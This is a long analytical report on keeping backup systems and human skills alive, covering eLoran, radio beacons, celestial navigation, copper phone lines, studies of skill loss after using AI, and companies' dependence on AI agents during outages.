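American officials received plenty of advice to keep Loran. *An evaluation of eLoran as a backup to GPS* reports that the FAA, the aviation regulator, considered Loran-C theoretically the best backup to GPS, provided it could meet certain conditions. In 2006 the transport department asked an independent team to settle the matter. Bradford Parkinson, the engineer who had led the development of GPS, chaired the team.

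Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues (2009), in *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran*, unanimously recommended finishing eLoran, an upgraded version of Loran-C, and running it for 20 years. eLoran has better clocks and a data channel for corrections. It can give a position to within 10–20 metres near a correction station, and the time to within 50 billionths of a second. The upgrade was already about 70% complete, at a cost of $159 million.

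Soon after the team delivered its advice, Navy technicians in San Diego switched on a test signal that blocked GPS across the city for about three hours. Two mobile-phone base stations shut down and perhaps 150 others worked poorly. An emergency pager network and the system ships use to avoid collisions also failed. The technicians eventually noticed their mistake. Government analysts took about 36 hours to estimate the signal's origin, and they picked an island across the bay from the real source.

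The government accepted the team's advice in March 2007, and in February 2008 the Department of Homeland Security announced that eLoran would be the national backup, as MarineLink's *DHS Adopts National Backup System to GPS* (2008) reported. About a year later the department removed Loran's funding. Its spokesman called the system antiquated, according to Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009).

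The White House budget document *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* argued that GPS was better, that only a small group of long-time users still relied on Loran-C, and that the main government departments had their own backups for critical uses. It projected that closing Loran-C would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. In its notice *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), the Coast Guard added that Loran-C had not been designed as a backup for GPS, and that organizations needing precise time could use a good local clock and a link to an official time source.

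This was partly true. Manufacturers had switched to GPS by the early 1990s, and Parkinson's team found that Loran-C receivers were almost impossible to buy, even used. eLoran receivers existed only as prototypes. The team also thought that a GPS failure probably posed little risk to life. So in 2010 the signal protected very few people. But this was an argument against Loran-C as it stood, which the government had already decided to replace with something better.

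The separate backups were also weaker than they seemed. Radio beacons helped only aircraft, and buoys and harbour pilots helped only ships near port. Local clocks could replace the GPS time signal for a few seconds to some hours, but the team found they often performed poorly.

Money was a closer question than either side suggested. The team's figures give the following cost for 20 years of eLoran.

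| Item | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Finishing the upgrade | 83 |
| Four new transmitters | 60 |
| Overdue repairs, mostly in Alaska | 289 |
| Running costs, at $20 million a year | 400 |
| Saving from not dismantling the old network | −146 |
| Total | 686 |

That is about $34 million a year, close to what the Coast Guard was already spending. The team said eLoran would in effect be free because it compared the dismantling cost with only the cost of the upgrade and new transmitters. The White House's $190 million seems to be just the running costs. If dismantling cost $146 million, the government would save only $44 million over the first five years.

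The Coast Guard had considered handing the Loran-C network to another agency that would build eLoran, according to its notice on the decision (U.S. Coast Guard, 2010). Instead, it began switching off the 24 American stations in February 2010.

### Trying to get Loran back

Congress soon reconsidered, and *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a government web page, lists the laws that followed. In December 2014 Congress passed a provision that halted the dismantling of the old stations, then repealed it just over a year later. In 2018 it told the transport department to set up a land-based backup for GPS time, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The country has since built eLoran test ranges but has not built a national service.

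Jamming has become much more common. In the slides for *Prioritizing PNT* (2026), British official Brammer lists heavy jamming in Ukraine that spills over into central Europe, and persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz. China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia never gave up Loran, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026).

Britain is the furthest along of the Western countries trying to rebuild their backups. Its neighbours closed their Loran stations around 2015 in favour of Galileo, despite British pleas to keep them open, according to GPS World's *UK leading the West in PNT with clocks, eLoran and quantum research*. Britain kept one transmitter, at Anthorn in north-west England. A single station cannot fix a ship's position, but it can broadcast the time, which Brammer says is what most essential services need.

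In November 2025 the UK government put £71 million into starting a national eLoran programme, according to its *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*. RNTF's *UK MOD moving on eLoran* says the plan is for six fixed transmitters. Officials have also ordered a portable military version for £6 million. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's notice to suppliers, *eLoran Programme* (2025), gives tentative dates: a contract around April 2027, a first service by the start of 2028 and a full one by 2030.

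The government estimates that losing satellite navigation would cost Britain £1.4 billion in a day and £7.64 billion in a week, according to its space strategy, reprinted in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026). At the daily rate, losses would reach £71 million in little more than an hour. But that sum pays only for the start of the work, and eLoran will help only users who have bought receivers.

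British planners have been strict about making backups independent of satellite navigation. Under Brammer's guidelines, they are to assume at least 30 days without it and remove any reliance on it from new systems as far as possible. The planners rejected low-orbit navigation satellites because these depend on GPS or its equivalents for time and position. An eLoran transmitter could have the same dependence, since it needs the exact time. Britain therefore plans to send time to the transmitters from its own atomic clocks by optical fibre, and is developing a separate satellite link for the same purpose.

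France has said it will join the British effort, and Canada's new policy on the subject names eLoran, according to RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026). The detailed Canadian proposal comes from a manager at Nautel, an RNTF member, so it is partly a sales pitch.

Rebuilding is slow even when a government is willing to pay. In 2006 Parkinson's team expected the United States to have eLoran working in less than three years, because the masts, sites and staff were already there. In October 2023 Britain committed to developing a proposal, and if it keeps to its timetable, full service will come about seven years later.

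### A minimum network of radio beacons

The FAA has taken a more careful approach to VOR beacons, which pilots used for navigation long before GPS. An aircraft's receiver uses a beacon's signal to work out the aircraft's direction from that beacon. Pilots can fly from one beacon to the next, or find their position from their directions from two beacons. Many American beacons are more than 30 years old and expensive to replace, and most pilots now navigate by GPS.

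In 2016 the FAA published a plan to close about a third of the 896 beacons in the 48 contiguous states and keep about 590 as what it calls the minimum operational network. It planned to finish by 2025 but later moved the date to 2030.

The FAA based this number on what a pilot would need if GPS failed in cloud. It decided that a pilot anywhere in those states should be within 100 nautical miles of a suitable airport where they could land using a VOR or an instrument landing system (radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway), without GPS, radar or other special equipment. Pilots should also be able to receive a beacon almost everywhere at 5,000 feet above the ground, to find their way to the airport. The FAA then added beacons for military use, for flights arriving over the ocean and for routes through the western mountains, where high ground blocks the signals. It excluded Alaska and Hawaii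 from the closures.

Longer range made many of the closures possible. The FAA used to guarantee ordinary low-altitude beacons out to only 40 nautical miles, but found that they could serve aircraft 70 nautical miles away at 5,000 feet and above. The longer range triples the area a beacon covers, so the FAA could remove some without opening large gaps.

The remaining backup is limited. A light aircraft flying at 120 knots takes 50 minutes to cover 100 nautical miles, so its pilot needs to carry enough fuel for that distance. The network mainly serves smaller aircraft, since most airliners can also work out their position from a separate set of distance-measuring stations. However, some newer small aircraft have no VOR receiver.

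The FAA has carefully worked out how many radio beacons to keep, but pilots' skills may be a greater weakness than a shortage of beacons. Nearly all of the airline pilots in Casner's study made significant errors when they had to navigate by beacon. Regular practice would probably do more for safety than keeping another fifty beacons.

eLoran's designers wanted to avoid this problem. Parkinson's team noted that navigators' traditional skills were fading as GPS gave them fewer chances to practise. They favoured a combined receiver that would switch from GPS to eLoran by itself and show the position on the same screen. Navigators would need no extra skill, but they would depend on one receiver for both systems.

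### Learning to navigate by the stars again

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation and later brought it back, much more cheaply than anyone can restore a transmitter network. Navigators using this method measure the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant, note the exact time, and use printed tables to work out the ship's position. The Naval Academy dropped its course in the late 1990s, and the Navy stopped training new officers in the skill in 2006. The Navy resumed officer training in 2011 because it worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS, and the academy brought back lessons in 2015.

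The academy began with only about three hours of teaching. If 1,000 students take three hours each, and an hour of their time is worth $50, the teaching uses about $150,000 of student time a year. Even with instructors and new sextants added, the total is far less than the tens of millions of pounds that Britain is spending on eLoran.

The Navy could resume teaching celestial navigation quickly because others had never stopped using it. International rules require merchant deck officers to learn it, so the merchant marine colleges had kept teaching it, and government astronomers still published the tables every year. If everyone had stopped in 1998, the Navy would have had to recreate the courses from old textbooks. Three hours is enough for only the basics, and at the usual rates of skill decay, an officer who never takes another sighting will be unreliable within about a year.

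A sextant is also a poor substitute for most uses of GPS. The table compares the navigation methods.

| Method | Typical accuracy | What commonly stops it | Supplies precise time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | A few metres | Jamming, spoofing, solar storms, satellite faults | Yes |
| eLoran | 10–20 metres near a correction station | Loss of transmitters | Yes |
| VOR | About a mile, 60 miles from the beacon | High ground, low altitude, loss of the beacon | No |
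| Celestial | One or two miles | Cloud, lack of practice | No |

Celestial navigation is accurate enough to get a ship across an ocean, but not to bring it into a foggy harbour. It also needs an accurate clock and cannot supply the time to a phone network. It shares almost no causes of failure with GPS, which makes it an excellent last resort for a warship's crew, but it would not have helped most of the people affected in San Diego.

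### Copper lines that carry their own power

A simple corded phone on a copper line works when the customer's house has no electricity, because the telephone exchange powers it by sending about 50 volts down the wire. The exchange has its own batteries and generators. Optical fibre carries no useful power, so a phone that runs over it stops in a power cut unless the home has a battery.

British phone companies plan to switch off the old copper network by the end of January 2027. They had aimed for the end of 2025, but in 2024 BT, the largest company, delayed the switch-off so that vulnerable customers could move to digital lines more safely. About 1.8 million people in Britain have personal alarms, usually a pendant or wrist button that calls for help after a fall. Many alarms made for copper lines do not work reliably on digital ones.

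In late 2023 Virgin Media, another large company, reported serious incidents in which customers' alarms had failed after it changed their lines. The industry then paused compulsory line changes. In December 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for disconnecting alarm users who had not responded to its messages about the change, even though the company knew of the danger. A lack of response was a bad reason to disconnect them, because people who need such an alarm are more likely than most to miss a letter or be unable to act on it.

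Ofcom's guidance says that phone companies should offer customers who depend on their landline a way to call the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut. The main companies later promised the government that they would work towards a longer period. An hour is enough for many faults, but in November 2021 Storm Arwen cut power to about a million British homes, and nearly 4,000 were still without it a week later. A mobile phone may not help, because many masts have little backup power. A storm that cuts the mains can therefore also disable fibre phones and the mobile network.

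American rules went further for a while. From 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required companies to offer home customers a battery that would last 24 hours, though customers had to pay for it. That rule expired in September 2025. A company mainly has to give notice before it removes copper wires, but it needs the FCC's approval to end a phone service. To get quick approval for a replacement, it has to show that the new service performs adequately and can reach 911.

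In March 2025 FCC staff eased several of these requirements, and in July the commission proposed removing more of them. State rules can still be an obstacle. In 2024 California's regulator refused to release AT&T from its duty to offer basic phone service to anyone in its area who asks. AT&T wants to stop using copper in most of its territory by the end of 2029.

The companies have a strong case for closing the old network. Much of the British exchange equipment dates from the 1980s. Its manufacturers no longer make spare parts, so engineers take them from closed exchanges, and the people who understand the equipment are retiring. Ofcom reported a 45% rise in serious incidents on the old network in 2024. Thieves steal copper cable, and water gets into it. Many households had already lost the ability to phone during a power cut, because they had bought cordless phones that need mains power.

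The cost per customer also rises as people leave the network. Suppose a network costs £400 million a year to run, however many people use it. Each customer's share is £20 with 20 million customers, £200 with two million, and £2,000 with 200,000. Well before the number falls to 200,000, it is cheaper to give everyone who needs them a large battery and an alarm that works on a mobile network. At £300 a person, equipping two million people would cost £600 million, as much as running the old network for 18 months.

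Closing the copper network is therefore reasonable if the companies replace the protection it gave, which a one-hour battery does not do. A battery that lasts a day or more would come much closer, but each home would then depend on its own battery, which can fail without anyone noticing. Exchanges have engineers to test their batteries, while a frail person living alone will probably not test the one behind the router.

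### Who pays for a backup that few people use

Little-used backups are hard to fund even when they are worth more than they cost. Parkinson's team found that no single group of users could justify eLoran for its own purposes, but all the groups together could. Suppose airlines, shipping, phone companies, emergency services and the armed forces would each gain $10 million a year from it. Their combined gain of $50 million would exceed the $34 million cost, but no group would pay $34 million to gain $10 million, and each would prefer the others to pay.

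eLoran also lacked a natural owner. The FAA received the money for upgrades while the Coast Guard ran the stations, and in 2003 the Coast Guard moved out of the transport department altogether. A later plan would have given eLoran to another part of Homeland Security, but Congress blocked it. Britain has tried to avoid this by putting the whole risk of losing satellite navigation and timing under one department, with one office to coordinate the alternatives.

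Users and governments can also wait for each other to commit. Parkinson's team thought people would not buy eLoran receivers until the government promised to run the system for at least 15 years. The team warned that making no decision would have the same effect as closing the network, since nobody would make or buy the equipment. The government then gave the small number of users as a reason to close the network.

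Budgets make the problem worse, because closing a backup saves money every year, while the loss it would prevent may never happen. Owners of black-start power plants face a similar problem. At $34 million a year, eLoran would have paid for itself if it prevented $1 billion of losses once every 29 years. Nobody can say with confidence whether it would have done so, because that depends on how many people would have bought receivers and how often GPS failed over a wide area.

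When the estimates are this uncertain, an owner can close a network but keep the parts that are hard to replace. Suppose keeping the masts, sites and radio frequencies costs $3 million a year, and restarting with them would cost $150 million less than building from nothing. Keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of wanting the network back is above about 2% a year. Congress did something like this in 2014 when it stopped the dismantling of Loran stations, but by then the transmitters had been off for four years and their crews had moved on to other work.

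## Unaided performance after using AI: endoscopists, programmers and students

An employer has to test its staff to learn what they can do without a machine. Researchers have begun to run such tests on people who use AI, including doctors who search the bowel for growths, programmers learning a new tool and high-school students practising mathematics. The doctors' results bear mainly on deskilling, because they already had the skill, while the programmers' and students' results bear on never-skilling, because they were still learning.

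### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

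Four Polish centres began using such software in late 2021, in a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares these unaided colonoscopies with those from roughly the three months before the software arrived. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before it arrived and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

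Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They had also stayed in practice, since they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. In the Pakistani jeans factory, workers who divided their time between manual and automatic machines kept nearly all of their original skill. If AI did cause the drop in Poland, the doctors had probably become less attentive rather than forgotten how to spot an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this view, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI.

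### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, 74% more than in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

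The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and older people have more adenomas. Across the study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients had dropped by five percentage points, detection would have fallen by only about one point. The later period also had more men, which should have raised detection slightly. Adjusting for age and sex left the drop in detection about the same size. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

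Detection with AI also suggests that something besides lost skill was involved. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with the software, down from 28.4% before they had it. A change in patients or a faster pace would explain lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that randomized trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had also grown used to it. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance, so it isn't conclusive.

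The drop was also uneven. Among the 19 doctors, the five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Some of their high starting rate may have been luck, which would make their later results look worse by comparison.

The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, as before. They found eight cancers, compared with six in the earlier period. These numbers are small, but the doctors seem to have mostly missed less dangerous growths.

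Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the result "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors who rely on the software to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what a growth is. That would be a reasonable trade while the software works, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definite answer.

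### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

The best check so far is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Its results differ from those of the Polish study, although Yuichi Mori co-wrote both. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

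| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, but afterwards they were not clearly better than at the start. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their final results are imprecise. Even for the experienced group, the data are compatible with a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

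The two studies also differed in what they measured and when. Pedersen and colleagues left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small growths. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. The Norwegians had stopped using it, and the experienced ones did their final colonoscopies an average of about four months after their AI-assisted ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish result better indicates how doctors would perform in the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian result how they would perform after some months.

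A Japanese study also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept up a higher rate in the rooms without AI, and those who had started with lower rates showed no significant change. Doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

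Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in the same data found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, and suggested that the software might draw their attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team replied that the patients probably differed in ways it had not recorded (*Reply to Henry and East*). It also conceded that the doctors had worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes the effects hard to separate.

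*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes the Polish finding as a signal from a single study rather than a demonstrated effect. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial, which the review does not count, weakens the signal somewhat. It is still unknown whether using AI makes experienced endoscopists worse when they work without it.

### Programmers learning a new library

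The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week. None knew Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. One group could ask an AI assistant for the correct code, and the other wrote the code by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

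The AI group averaged 50% and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that published the study and sells coding tools. Its chart shows the second group nearer 65%, but the gap is large either way. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

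The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. People who worked by hand ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. This is worrying for any plan to fall back on manual work, because people who take over from a failed system often have to start by working out what went wrong.

Some ways of using AI were associated with much higher scores than others. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

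| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a little, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

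The people in the last three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better. All of them had used the assistant to improve their understanding, whether or not it also wrote the code. Those who asked only about concepts were faster than every group except the one that delegated everything. However, people chose how to use the AI, and keener or more able programmers may have asked better questions. Each group also had only two to seven people, so the scores are very imprecise. A programmer who switches from delegating to asking questions would probably learn more, but this experiment can't show how much.

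Participants took the quiz right after the task, so it doesn't measure how much they remembered later. Some of the AI group might also have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio. But the experiment may understate the problem for programmers who delegate more. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, with engineers approving it. An engineer who mostly approves finished code has fewer chances to learn from getting stuck.

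Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. The site did not stop people using AI, so two users could submit equally good answers even if only one was learning. Yao therefore checked which users reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that people who use AI to support their practice reach these contests, while those who use it to replace practice do not. The evidence is observational and comes from an unusually keen group, but it shows how a test without AI can reveal a difference that is not visible in ordinary work.

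### Students with two kinds of tutor

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with AI tutors in high-school mathematics. Students with an unrestricted tutor solved more practice problems than classmates without one. According to a summary by Singh and colleagues, these students scored lower than classmates who had never had the tutor once the researchers took it away. A tutor designed to give hints did not have this effect.

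The comparison between the two tutors is better evidence than the programming study that a tool's design affects how much people learn, because the researchers decided which tutor students had, while the programmers chose how to use AI. Students who can get the answer by asking have little reason to work it out, but students who get only a hint still have to do some of the work.

Students' success when practicing with a tutor was also a poor sign of how much they had learned. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought the unrestricted tutor was a success. The Finnish accounting firm's managers made a similar mistake when they judged their staff by reports that a program had produced.

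### Why newcomers may matter more for a fallback

Refresher practice can often restore a lost skill, but learning it for the first time can take much longer. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish programme in which new endoscopists had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. An experienced doctor who has become too reliant on AI should need far fewer.

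Never-skilling also grows as staff turn over. Suppose 20 people run an operation, all trained to do it by hand, and two leave at random each year. If their replacements learn only to supervise the AI, about 12 of the 20 will have had manual training after five years, seven after ten, and two or three after 20. The veterans may be rusty, but while many remain, a few weeks of practice could enable the staff to run the operation by hand again. Once only two or three remain, the employer also has trouble finding teachers. Matt Beane, a management researcher, told Communications of the ACM that AI can make senior engineers more productive while depriving younger ones of the chance to work with experts.

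A newcomer's failure to learn a skill is harder to notice than a veteran's loss of one. Regular testing can warn managers that a veteran's scores are falling, but a newcomer has no earlier score to compare. Newcomers can be compared with people who trained without AI, but those people become scarce once everybody uses it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a further danger in medical training, "mis-skilling", in which people learn to do something wrongly and believe they have learned it properly. In an emergency, someone confident in the wrong method could do more damage than someone who knows they need help.

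But AI does not always hold learners back. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer on each inspection, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from the software's frequent alerts.

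The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Earlier research cited in the same paper found detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees, so three doctors could easily beat three others by five points for reasons unrelated to AI. The result is still plausible, because these trainees handled the camera and searched the bowel themselves, while the software pointed out things they had missed, much as a tutor gives hints.

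The table shows which problem each study is relevant to and how much its participants had used AI. The Norwegian trial appears twice because it included doctors at different stages.

| Study | Bears on | Use of AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Deskilling | About three months | Worse |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Deskilling | 100–312 colonoscopies each | No clear change |
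| Okumura and colleagues | Deskilling | Up to three years | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | Partly never-skilling | 69–107 colonoscopies each | No clear change |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Never-skilling | Initial training | Better |
| Shen and Tamkin | Never-skilling | Up to 35 minutes | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues | Never-skilling | Practice in one school subject | Worse with the unrestricted tutor only |

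The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is therefore better than the evidence that it erodes an expert's skill, but it comes from short tasks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also finds that, across controlled experiments, people do better with AI and then the same or worse without it, depending heavily on how they used it. The paper does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. One reason for the uncertainty is that employers and AI companies can easily record how people use the skills they have, but can rarely record whether newcomers are acquiring them.

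### From a skill test to an outage

The losses in these studies are modest compared with those in earlier cases. Without AI, the Polish doctors' detection rate was still 79% of what it had been, and the programmers who had learned with AI scored about 75% as high as those who had learned without it. By contrast, British air traffic staff could enter flight plans at less than a tenth of the normal rate. Most organizations would have a very good manual fallback if every employee could do three-quarters as well without AI.

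An organization's output can fall much further than the average person's score. If a job passes through ten people who each do their step correctly 95% of the time, the whole job comes out right about 60% of the time. If each person's accuracy drops to 90%, that falls to about 35%. A real team might do better than this because colleagues catch one another's mistakes, or worse if everyone has relied on the same AI to do the checking. None of these studies tested a whole team, so they don't show which is more likely.

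The studies also took away only the AI. The Polish doctors still had their cameras, patient records and colleagues, and the programmers had a quiet task with instructions. In an outage, staff might have to rebuild missing information, work out what the AI had already done and decide which jobs can wait, all while work piles up. Quizzes on a programming library and adenoma detection rates don't measure how well people do this.

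A better test would switch off AI during normal work for a team that had used it for several years, and measure the team's output and mistakes. The Finnish accounting firm came closest to this by accident, but its program was not AI and nobody had tested the accountants beforehand.

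## Companies that run on AI agents and what going back would take

No company seems to have published a test in which it switched off its AI and measured how a whole team coped. Accidents provide some evidence instead. On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the main AI services failed, and their customers had to wait or do without them for up to three and a half hours. Ford has spent three years hiring veteran engineers because its automated quality systems fell short. Neither case involved a company that had handed its whole operation to AI agents, so estimating what going back would take also requires some calculation.

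### How much of the work agents do

Software companies publish the clearest figures. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Singh and colleagues put Google's share at about three-quarters. To maintain their output without AI, Google's engineers would have to write about four times as much code by hand as they do now, and Anthropic's more than ten times as much.

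These figures probably overstate the dependence. Engineers still decide what to build, and a company can usually postpone a new feature for a month without much harm. Agents that answer customers or send out repair crews are harder to do without, because that work arrives every day. Companies publish much less about how much of this work they have handed over to agents.

Approving an agent's work also does little to maintain the skill of doing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so people begin to approve requests without looking closely. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is right if it passes the tests. Some become so unfamiliar with the code that they have trouble fixing even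 simple problems. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them, which is Bainbridge's argument applied to office work. Their article is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people's own accounts.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI-written code, and that debugging has become slower. The outage figure is hard to interpret, since code written by people causes outages too. Slower debugging is the bigger concern for a manual fallback, because staff who take over from agents may have to start by fixing a fault in code that none of them wrote.

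### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude and Grok, a model from SpaceXAI, began failing within minutes of each other. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, began failing more than an hour later. The table gives Pacific times and causes from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

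| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:30 am | 9:16 am | An infrastructure problem |
| Grok | 6:30 am | About 10:00 am | An outage at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | 9:55 am, after a fix at 8:17 and more errors | A routing error, for the first period |

The three incidents overlapped for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Single outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to go down at once. Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, though Google had not confirmed an outage when Walker wrote.

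The documented effects of the outage are modest. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that users in the United States filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that people working with a coding agent that morning couldn't switch to either of the obvious alternatives. Some Codex users also had to pair their mobile devices again afterwards. Nobody seems to have measured how much work companies lost, or how many had staff who carried on by hand.

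According to the status-page times that Cornelißen lists, Anthropic's engineers identified the cause within 15 minutes but took almost two and a half hours more to deploy a fix. Customers could do nothing to speed this up. Norsk Hydro could rebuild its own computers after its cyberattack, but a company that rents a model depends on its vendor to know how to restore it.

A three-hour disruption is also a mild test, because most office work can wait a morning. Anthropic's incident record *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a network fault in March that disrupted two Claude models for nearly ten hours, and engineers had to move the work to healthy machines. Anthropic reported higher error rates in both incidents, so some requests may still have gone through. A company that got through these disruptions by waiting has not shown that it could work by hand for a month.

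### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford's problem lasted much longer than an outage, and its automation kept running throughout. In June 2026, the company said it had relied too heavily on AI to check vehicle quality and had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to fix the resulting problems (Cabili, 2026, *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails*). Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that feeding its design requirements into an AI system would produce a high-quality product.

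Poon also said that Ford had paid too little attention to the experience of engineers who had worked through many product cycles, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers as AI Falls Short* (2026). This fits Polanyi's argument. Design requirements are easy to give to a machine because they are the part of an engineer's knowledge that is already written down, but they may leave out how a part that meets every requirement can still rattle after a month.

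The veterans now lead troubleshooting sessions and teach junior engineers. They have also overhauled the AI tools to flag defects before parts reach the assembly line. Ford still uses AI to inspect cars, but fixing the automation required people who understood the work. Ford would have needed them even if it never intended to work by hand again.

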